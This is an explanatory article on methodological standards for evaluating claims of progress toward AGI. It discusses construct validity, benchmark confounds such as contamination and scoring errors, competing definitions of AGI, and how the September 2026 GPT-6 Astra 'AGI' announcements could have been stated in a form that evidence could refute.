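# Methodological Standards for Evaluating Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence

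## What a claim of progress toward AGI asserts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant machines that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations", such as running a mine or planning a battle. The machines did not need to be conscious or resemble a brain.

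The researchers who made the term popular did not know of that paper. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI in about 2002 and could not settle on a title. Shane Legg, a former colleague now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), which Legg co-wrote, puts this in 2001.) The name reflected dissatisfaction with the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought AI had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, and wanted to return to its original goal.

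None of these people attached a test to the term, and the words "general" and "intelligence" make one hard to write. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea what intelligence means. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a collection of some 70 definitions of intelligence and points out that, because of this disagreement, each research programme ends up judging progress by its own standard. Psychologists also disagree about whether general intelligence exists. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, which many psychologists attribute to a single underlying factor, but Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines.

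The meaning of AGI has also changed. Common definitions dropped physical work once it became clear that machines would continue to struggle with handling physical objects. More recently, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), many people have conflated generality with superhuman skill, although a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale of AGI in 2023 but did not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must perform to count as general, or how to measure the human level. Burnell and colleagues still found no clear framework for measuring progress in March 2026. There was therefore no agreed procedure for checking OpenAI's September 2026 statement that AGI might have arrived or be imminent.

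### From an ability to a score

Under any definition of AGI, a claim of progress rests on a chain of inferences. Nobody can observe an ability such as reasoning directly, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. Psychologists call this kind of ability a construct. The researcher defines the construct, picks tasks that should require it, scores the answers, and interprets the score as evidence about the construct. A benchmark supplies a fixed set of tasks, whose individual questions are called items, and a scoring rule. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about the construct. It depends as much on how the score is interpreted as on the test itself, since the same mathematics score can be good evidence about school arithmetic and poor evidence about legal judgement.

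GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021, is a convenient example. A problem of this type might be to find how many rolls remain when a baker fills six trays with twelve rolls each and sells fifty. The scoring rule compares the model's final number with the answer key, 22. Leading models now solve nearly all such problems, so GSM8K no longer distinguishes between them, but few benchmarks have had as much scrutiny. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, uses it as a worked example.

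GSM8K's definition of what it measures is vague. Its creators presented the problems as a probe of "informal reasoning ability" but attributed their difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from either. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced construct validity in 1955, proposed defining a construct through a theory that relates it to other constructs and to things one can observe. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends this approach for AI. A theory of mathematical reasoning might predict that a model able to solve the baker's problem will also solve it when the baker becomes a florist, and that long division is a separate skill. Without such predictions, "reasoning" is little more than a name for the score. Building a theory of something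 as complex as reasoning is difficult, and many benchmark designers lack even a settled definition to start from. Of the reviewed benchmarks that defined their target at all, Bean and colleagues judged that nearly half used a contested definition.

Even when the definition is sound, the choice of tasks can break the chain. A model may set up the baker's problem correctly and then make a mistake multiplying or subtracting. Or it may have met the problem during training and remember the answer. Both are confounds, meaning factors other than the one under study that could have produced the result. The GSM8K paper gave its own model a calculator to deal with arithmetic mistakes, but the calculator is not part of the benchmark, so a score obtained without one is not quite comparable.

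For school mathematics, scoring is nearly the safest link, but it still introduces some errors. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that the automatic rules that pick the final number out of a model's response sometimes miss a valid answer and mark it wrong. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports that under 2 percent of the problems themselves contain critical errors. Flaws this rare hardly matter when models score 50 percent, but when two models score 96 and 97 percent, flawed items could account for the whole difference.

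Claims about AGI depend mostly on the last link, the interpretation of the score. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but worry when people take the result as evidence of logical reasoning. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes how people usually extrapolate much further. A model does well on tests in several subjects, and someone reads this as general reasoning, expects a product built on the model to do professional work, and expects human reviewers to catch its mistakes. Good evidence for each step separately does not amount to good evidence for the conclusion, because the studies may concern different software, tasks and outcomes.

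Testing more subjects does not solve this problem. A generally capable system would be expected to score highly in law, mathematics and coding, but so would a system that does well whenever questions are short, self-contained and similar to its training material. Both hypotheses predict the same results on every item in the test, so adding a fourth subject in the same format cannot distinguish between them. The evaluator has to test cases where the predictions differ, such as long tasks or tasks with tools that are new to the system.

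### What an outsider can vary

In an experiment, the investigator changes one factor, holds the others fixed and compares the results. In an observational study, the investigator records existing differences and tries to work out what caused them. Someone outside an AI company can experiment freely with the questions a model receives, but can study the effects of its training only by observation.

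Singh and colleagues ran an experiment of the first kind on GSM8K. They changed the people, objects and events in the problems but kept the calculation and the answer, then tested fourteen model configurations. All fourteen lost accuracy, by 2.6 to 6.8 percentage points. Paraphrases of the same problems, which serve as a control for the effect of rewording alone, changed scores much less, between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of 1. The facts of the story thus seem to affect the answer when they should not. But the researchers also discarded many variants that three reference models had all answered correctly, because these might be too easy. The remaining problems therefore tend to be harder, and some of the drop may come from that selection. Accuracy fell further when they rewrote problems from two existing collections that had already altered GSM8K in other ways, such as by changing the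 numbers. For these doubly altered problems, they report an average relative drop of about 28 percent with the strictest filter, a figure that depends on the filter as well as on the models.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, also varied how strongly the problems were altered. The study tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of 100 school problems, and most of these versions were graded by severity. The stronger models coped with rewording. All four fell below 80 percent of their normal accuracy when given sufficiently forceful contradictory instructions, and all tended to compute an answer to problems with an impossible premise instead of objecting. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current ones, but the design can be used with any model that accepts text.

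Causes are harder to establish. To find out whether models had memorised GSM8K, researchers commissioned GSM1k, a set of a thousand new problems matched to the originals on human solve rate, number of steps and size of answer. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, while the leading model families showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). The drop is an experimental result, since the researchers chose the questions, but the claim that memorisation caused it is an inference from observation, because nobody controlled which models saw GSM8K in training. The new problems might instead be harder in a way the matching missed. Searching a model's training data for GSM8K problems can help settle the question, but most leading developers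 do not publish that data.

The same difficulty affects nearly every explanation of why a new model beats its predecessor. The two usually differ in size, data and training method. If the company credits the training method, outsiders cannot hold size and data constant to check. The company could train two models that differ in only one of these respects, but this is so expensive at full scale that developers mostly try it on small models and extrapolate. An outsider can therefore test by experiment whether a new model solves more problems of a given type than the last one, but the claim that it does so because it learned to reason has to rest on a different and generally weaker kind of evidence.

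### Where the methods come from

Other sciences have long worked under similar constraints. Psychologists have developed ways to use test answers to infer abilities they cannot observe directly. Researchers who study animals and infants cannot ask their subjects how they reached an answer, so they have learned to look for simpler explanations of an impressive performance, as with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, Mitchell argues that AI evaluators largely neglect to control for such explanations.

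Evaluators can borrow from clinical trials the practice of committing to outcome measures and an analysis plan before seeing the data, which matters most when a company tests its own product. They can learn from epidemiology how to study causal questions when an experiment can't be run. Researchers could not assign people to smoke for thirty years, so they built the case against tobacco from many observational studies with different weaknesses.

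Methods for testing people only partly transfer to AI models. An evaluator with access to a fixed version of a model can give it both forms of a question hundreds of times, with no memory carried over between attempts, which no psychologist can do with a human subject. But tests designed for people rely on human limits. A high mark in a licensing exam suggests that a person understands the subject partly because people cannot memorise thousands of near-identical questions, whereas a model may have done something close to that.

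### Models, systems and single successes

A claim of progress should also specify whether it is about a model or a system. The model is the trained network. The system is the model together with its standing instructions, tools, memory and sometimes other models it can call on. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including the number of attempts it allows. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because people use the whole system. They acknowledge the awkward result that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a question about a historical event tests memory if the system has no internet access, but tests searching if it does.

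Suppose last year's model answered in a plain chat window, and this year's can run code and try ten times. A customer may rightly call the new product better, but the comparison does not show that the network improved, because the harness (the tools and number of attempts the model is given) changed too. Others can check a claim of progress only if it specifies the model version and the harness.

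A well-specified claim of progress also makes clear whether a system did something once or can do it in general. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, and Burnell and colleagues note that results on complex tasks can differ wildly between repetitions. If a system has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. It would then be accurate to report either that the system solved the problem or that it nearly always fails. Bean and colleagues cite a case in which repeated trials showed that a model could solve certain tasks but was unlikely to. One properly checked success proves that the system can solve a task, which is sometimes all that matters. A claim of general ability concerns the success rate over a described range of tasks, most of which nobody has tried,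 so supporting it requires testing a sample of them.

### The order of the work

To test a claim of progress toward AGI, an evaluator first chooses a definition and states what result would refute the claim. The evaluator then chooses or designs a test, gathers evidence that it measures the intended ability, and controls for other ways of earning a high score. If the claim mentions human level, people have to take the same test under comparable conditions. The evaluator fixes the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting results, and afterwards works out whether the newer model has improved and by how much. Evidence from real work and from previously unsolved problems can then support or undercut the test scores, and outsiders check the whole evaluation. Researchers and companies seldom complete all of these steps, and even a complete evaluation leaves some questions about AGI open.

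## Choosing a definition and saying what would refute the claim

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to StudioMeyer, he had spoken more cautiously earlier in the briefing, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and that AGI had become "a much more gray, fuzzy thing", then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Wu (吴, 2026) recalls in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that, not long before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the term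 was extremely vague.

It is hard to say what would have proved either Brockman or Huang wrong. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from just before the launch, Brockman suggested that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Read literally, that is a forecast about public opinion covering three models, and a survey would test it better than a benchmark. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Huang and Nvidia have described AGI as a system that passes professional certifications and standardised tests in a range of fields with top marks, but the post did not mention this definition. TechSpot (2026) also noted that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and that he had based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents. Because the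 grounds changed, a critic who had rebutted the first declaration would have to start again with the second.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) a week after the launch. The Society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Because no single test is generally accepted, it compared Astra's results against the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's.

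Many of these tests are awkward to apply to Astra. The Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain by its design. The coffee test, which Scientific American describes as entering a stranger's home and making a pot of coffee, needs a robot. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

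The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra scored 59.3 percent on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which Wu considers closer to real office work. On the unfamiliar interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, it scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness. ARC Prize, the organisation behind that test, cautioned that even a saturated score should not count as proof of AGI. Readers can cite these figures for or against Brockman, depending on whether they equate AGI with hard mathematics or office work.

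On September 8, OpenAI announced its most striking result of that week, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. This was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The AGI Society pointed out that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. Producing the proof therefore cannot count as evidence for a claim about Astra.

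The proof is correct. Quanta Magazine reports that it passed a check in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The remaining dispute is whether it answers the right question, because it relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. Scientific American explains that this solves the problem as written, though not as many experts imagine it. According to Chen's *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026), the Clay Institute said in September that the problem appeared to be solved, but its rules require formal publication and at least two years of acceptance by mathematicians. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof that needs no outside force, but they had not released the key computer calculations by the end of that month. The prize was still unclaimed on December 3, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle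 Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), and OpenAI has said it will not seek it.

### What each definition requires a tester to measure

Brockman and Huang had plenty of definitions to choose from, and the choice would have determined what evidence they needed.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. By this standard, a chess program that needed a billion practice games is not very intelligent, however well it plays. A tester therefore has to measure how much knowledge and experience the system needed to learn a skill, as well as how well it finally performs, using tasks for which neither the system nor its developers could prepare. An outsider can count the moves a model makes while solving a new puzzle, but it is much harder to measure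 the model's prior experience without access to its training data. The definition is also narrower than the usual meaning of "general". The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out many other aspects of AGI.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades performance separately from breadth. Its levels run from "emerging", roughly equal to an unskilled person, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, to "superhuman", better than everyone. A system can be superhuman at one narrow task and only emerging across a wide range of tasks. Under this scheme, the claim that "AGI has arrived" is incomplete unless it states the level. To show that a system is competent, a tester has to supply a list of tasks, because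 the scale doesn't include one, and recruit people with the relevant skill for each task, such as translators for translation.

A more specific proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of how human mental abilities divide into groups. It adapts psychologists' tests for people and gives each domain a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with particularly serious weaknesses in storing long-term memories. Testers can reproduce such a score, which is a great advantage. The weakness of the method is that the theory groups abilities partly by which test scores rise and fall together in people, and a language model's abilities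 may group differently.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, acknowledge this difficulty for their own list: some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and machines may have abilities that people lack. They name ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception, the extraction of information from the senses;
- generation, the production of speech, text, movements or computer commands;
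- attention, the ability to focus on what matters;
- learning from experience, study or instruction;
- memory, the storage and retrieval of information over time;
- reasoning, the drawing of valid conclusions;
- metacognition, the knowledge and control of one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several basic faculties. For each faculty, the tester gives the system and a broad sample of adults the same unpublished tasks, then calculates the percentage of people the system outperforms. This produces ten percentiles, which are not combined into an overall score. How the system reaches its answers does not matter. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people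 can do, and others can test this prediction. But in March 2026 they found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Anyone applying this framework to Astra in September would probably have had to build some of the tests first.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wu separates this into three conditions: the system must do a broad range of work, do it better than people, and do it with a high degree of autonomy. Testers must make each condition more specific before they can measure it. Suppose a system outperforms people in six of an economy's ten occupations, and these six employ 30 percent of the workers but pay 55 percent of the wages. The system does "most" of the work if one counts occupations or wages, but not if one counts workers. Testers must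 also decide whether "humans" means the average worker in a job or the best, and how often a person may step in before the system stops being autonomous. Manual work counts too, since the charter makes no exception for it. Astra's 59.3 percent on professional tasks does not show whether the definition is met, because we would need the score of human professionals on the same tasks to tell whether 59.3 is better or worse than theirs.

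The last standard is a bet made at the end of 2024 between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of companies' claims about language models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They agreed on ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027, with eight successes counting as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Three of them require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that completed the other seven tasks but none of these three would fail, as would nearly every human. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* therefore objects that several of the tasks look more like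 superintelligence than AGI.

When Astra appeared, Marcus wrote in a post, discussed on an online forum under the title *On Progress Toward AGI*, that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. Astra's part in formalising the Navier–Stokes proof, announced days later, makes his claim contestable for the proof-conversion task. But that task covers arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, so one conversion does not complete it. The two sides would need to agree on a sample of proofs and a pass rate.

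After Huang's post, Marcus rightly complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Forrester criticises him for turning to the ten tasks when that definition was available. Sceptics who change their standard after seeing a result make their position as hard to refute as Huang's.

### How the rule for combining scores decides the verdict

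Most of these definitions involve several abilities, so the tester needs a rule for combining the scores into one verdict. The choice of rule can affect that verdict more than the scores do. For example, one system might score 90 out of 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth, while another scores 75 on all ten. The geometric mean in the table is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

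| System | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90, one at 10 | 82 | 72 | 10 |
| All ten abilities at 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

With a pass mark of 70, the uneven system passes comfortably on the mean and narrowly on the geometric mean, but fails badly on the minimum. Of the two systems, it ranks first on the mean and second on the other measures. A company that picked its rule after seeing the scores could announce whichever result it preferred.

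The right rule depends on what the system is for. An ordinary mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is reasonable if users can work around the weakness, say by keeping a database for a model that forgets. It is less reasonable for work that needs every ability. Suppose a job has ten steps, one for each ability, and each score is the chance of getting that step right, independently of the others. The uneven system then finishes the job 0.9⁹ × 0.1 of the time, or about 4 percent, and the even system 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. Neither would be much use, but the even one does slightly better, which matches their ranking by geometric mean.

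The geometric mean is also flawed because it depends heavily on where a scale starts. If the uneven system had no ability in its weak area and scored 0 there, its geometric mean would be 0. If the test of that area were multiple choice with four options, the same system would score about 25 by guessing, and its geometric mean would be about 79. The minimum is less sensitive to this problem, but it depends entirely on one test, so a single badly made test can determine the result.

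Hendrycks and colleagues take the ordinary mean of ten equally weighted domain scores, so a system that scored zero in one domain could still reach 90 percent. This does not affect what counts as a full score, because the total reaches 100 percent only if every domain does, and other rules for combining the scores would then give the same result. The choice of rule does matter when lower scores are used to describe progress. GPT-5's score of 57 percent does not mean that it could do 57 percent of what an educated adult can do, or that 57 percent of the work of building AGI was complete.

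Burnell and colleagues give no total, but they describe patterns that a reader might take as thresholds. One is scoring above the human median in all ten faculties, which is a much higher bar than matching an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would clear it. They are related, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would clear it. The bar seems about right for a claim that a system can stand in for any member of a workforce, but too strict for a claim that it resembles a single typical adult.

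### Whether AGI is a fit target for research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal rather than try to define it better. They object partly on methodological grounds. When a goal has no settled meaning, no result can count against a claim to have approached it, and almost any impressive result can count in favour. Researchers explore a model, find something striking and write it up as though they had set out to test a hypothesis. Or they build a tool that works and present this as a scientific finding, without saying what result would have shown them to be wrong. The word "general" adds to the ambiguity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of it in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle,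 and whether its test tasks were absent from its training.

They also object that a definition of AGI contains value judgements, which its proponents tend to present as technical matters. They compare intelligence with health, because calling someone healthy is partly a judgement about which conditions are desirable. In their view, OpenAI's definition reduces a range of social and scientific considerations to economic ones. They also doubt the value of tests such as ARC, whose creators hoped to broaden the field's research, because in practice these tests become another leaderboard for developers to climb, with heavy press attention. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider group of people.

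The researchers who build frameworks share much of this diagnosis. Burnell and colleagues argue that ambiguity about AGI encourages subjective claims and hinders governance, and Hendrycks and colleagues that it obscures the gap between current AI and human cognition. They conclude that AGI needs a more precise definition. Burnell and colleagues present their ten faculties as a practical starting point, not a definitive account of cognition. A more precise definition would also have a practical use. Brockman and Huang made their announcements whether or not researchers approved of the term, and investors and governments need some way to check such announcements.

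This answers the complaint about method well, because a test can show that a system is below the human median in attention. It does little to answer the complaint about values. No experiment can show that each domain deserves exactly a tenth of the total, or that wages are a better measure of work than hours. Someone has to make these choices, and an evaluator can state them openly and report whether different ones would change the verdict.

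Without a definition of AGI, neither "Astra is AGI" nor "Astra is not AGI" can be tested. Johnson, another expert whom ACS interviewed, does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, on the ground that no definition is stable enough to judge by. That is a reason to reject the announcement as uninformative, but not as false. To show that it is false, one has to pick a definition and show that Astra fails it.

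### The September claim in a form that evidence could refute

Suppose Brockman had wanted to be held to the statement, and had chosen the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues. The claim might have read:

> The September 3, 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, with a published harness and no human help, performs at least as well as the median adult in a described sample on each of the ten faculties. The tasks are unpublished, and Astra and the adults receive the same instructions and tools.

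This version specifies the system, the people, the tasks and the rule for combining scores. It still needs a statement of what would refute it. The evaluator could calculate a range of uncertainty for Astra's score minus the human median in each faculty. If the whole range lies below zero for any faculty, the claim is false. If the whole range lies above zero for all ten, the claim stands. Any other result is inconclusive, and the evaluator collects more data. OpenAI would have to publish these conditions before the testing began.

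The width of the range matters because each of the ten comparisons could produce a mistake. With the usual 95 percent ranges, a system exactly at the human median in every faculty would have about a 22 percent chance of failing at least one comparison by bad luck (1 − 0.975¹⁰, if the errors are independent). Using 99.5 percent ranges reduces that chance to about 2.5 percent but requires more testing.

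To test a claim based on OpenAI's charter, the evaluator would instead draw tasks at random from all paid work, weighted by hours, and give each task both to Astra, working alone, and to someone who does that job for a living. Graders who did not know which was which would compare the results. If Astra's work was better on half of the tasks or fewer, the claim would be false for that sample. Physical tasks would count as losses unless Astra had a robot. Nvidia's definition would be by far the easiest to test, because the evaluator would need only a list of professional exams and the mark that counts as top tier in each. Astra might well pass, but success in exams is weak evidence of competence at work.

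The same model could meet Nvidia's definition, fail OpenAI's and leave the ten-faculty claim undecided without the results contradicting each other. For the ten-faculty claim, it would also make sense for the evaluator to start with the faculty the model is most likely to fail, since one clear failure refutes the claim and support for it requires all ten. GPT-5 was especially weak in long-term memory, so testing that early could make the other nine tests unnecessary.

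## Building a test and checking what it measures

An evaluator checking the ten-faculty version of Brockman's claim would need, among other things, a test of learning. A simple test might give a system the rules of an invented card game and ask which moves are legal. The system could do well because it learned the rules or because the game resembles rummy. It could also learn the rules but do badly because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers.

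Bean and colleagues measured how often benchmark designers guard against such problems. They started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts answer the same questions about each. They had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, and agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so their percentages are less precise than they look. The study also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

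### From a definition to a scoring rule

A useful definition rules things out. For the card-game test, learning might mean acquiring a rule or procedure during a session, from instruction, examples or correction, and applying it to new cases. This excludes physical skills and remembering the rule next week, which is long-term memory. Where researchers cannot agree on a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating what the ability is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. They found that 78.2 percent of the benchmarks came with a definition but that 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. A contested definition does not disqualify a test, but it means that two tests of "learning" can give different results without either being faulty.

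The next step is to separate the ability into parts. A system might follow written rules perfectly but fail to work out a rule from ten examples, and an average over both would hide this. In the review, 61.2 percent of benchmarks aimed to measure a combination of abilities. One benchmark of "agentic capabilities" required a model to recognise what the user wanted and to produce output in a set structure. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately.

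A benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and the tester should describe that set before drawing from it. To test learning, for example, the tester could list kinds of material (games, invented grammars, office procedures), levels of complexity and lengths of instruction, then draw items at random from each combination. Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks used any random sampling. Another 12.3 percent relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and 27.0 percent did so in part. Such data can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on it is therefore poor evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers. Reused questions are also more likely to be in a model's training data.

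A scoring rule can introduce its own errors. Most of the benchmarks (81.3 percent) at least partly used exact matching, which marks an answer correct only if it is the same as the answer key. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) describes how this went wrong on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The study's instructions told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 puzzles asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions could not get these right, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

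The learning test should give no credit for what the system already knew. The tester could ask about legal moves before and after the system reads the rules, and score the gain. If one system goes from 60 to 90 percent and another from 10 to 80, they gain 30 and 70 points. But the first could gain at most 40 points and the second 90, so they achieved nearly the same share of their possible gains, 75 and 78 percent. Either scoring method is defensible, so the tester should choose one before seeing the results. A comparison also needs an estimate of how much of a lead could be luck. Only 16.0 percent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

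Finally, the tester removes demands unrelated to the ability being tested. Of the benchmarks, 21.1 percent required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. Some models have trouble producing such formats, so Bean and colleagues suggest testing that skill separately and allowing retries. Refusals can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability. When Desai and colleagues ran WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and the scoring rule counted each refusal as a wrong answer. That rule makes sense for measuring how much help a user could get from the model, but it produces a score that is far too low as a measure of what the model knows.

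*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI the terms psychologists use for the two ways a test can fail to measure what it is meant to. Construct underrepresentation means that the test covers only part of the ability, as when a test of learning contains only card games. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the ability affects the scores, as refusals do on WMDP.

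### Kinds of validity

Careful construction makes it more likely that a test measures the intended ability, but the tester still has to check. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4 percent of the papers offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. Such evidence comes in several kinds, which the learning test can illustrate:

- face validity, whether the test looks right: a reader who sees a system study new rules and then apply them would agree that this looks like learning;
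- content validity, whether the items cover the whole ability: a test with written rules but no worked examples would fall short;
- criterion validity, whether the scores agree with a standard that people already accept: systems that do well should also get high ratings from teachers who have spent a day instructing them;
- predictive validity, a form of criterion validity in which the standard comes later: the scores should forecast which systems will pick up a company's procedures next month;
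- convergent validity, whether the scores agree with other tests of the same ability: systems that learn card games well should also learn invented grammars well;
- discriminant validity, whether the scores agree less with tests of other abilities: the ranking should differ from the ranking on a vocabulary test.

Face validity is the weakest of these. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, point out that the length of a column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness, yet it is a very good one. A test can also look suitable and still be a poor measure. Personality questionnaires look like a natural way to learn how a model tends to behave, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave.

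This 2026 study compared how the models described themselves with ratings of 2,500 of their responses to prompts that called for actual behaviour, and found that the two diverged.

A very high correlation with another measure can also be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence question that correlated 0.95 with schoolchildren's ages, because it would measure little except age. By the same logic, a test of machine reasoning that correlated 0.95 with model size would add little information beyond the size.

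### Separating the ability from the format

Two tests can produce correlated scores because they measure the same ability or because they use the same format. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to tell these explanations apart. The researcher measures each of several abilities by each of several methods, then puts all the correlations in one table. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

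Suppose a researcher tests many models on reasoning and knowledge, each by multiple choice and by essay. These are invented results:

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.70 | | |
| Reasoning, essay | 0.50 | 0.35 | |
| Knowledge, essay | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.50 and the two knowledge tests at 0.55 even though their formats differ, which is evidence of convergent validity. Tests that share neither ability nor format correlate less, at 0.35 and 0.30, so reasoning and knowledge seem to be somewhat distinct. But the highest correlations, 0.70 and 0.65, are between tests of different abilities in the same format. A model's rank on the multiple-choice reasoning test predicts its rank on the multiple-choice knowledge test better than its rank on the essay reasoning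 test. A researcher who had used only multiple choice would have seen the 0.70 and might have concluded that reasoning and knowledge were nearly the same.

Noise makes such tables harder to interpret. If repeating each test gives scores that correlate only 0.6 with the first set, two tests of exactly the same ability would correlate at about 0.6 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.6). A correlation of 0.50 between the two reasoning tests would then be close to the maximum expected.

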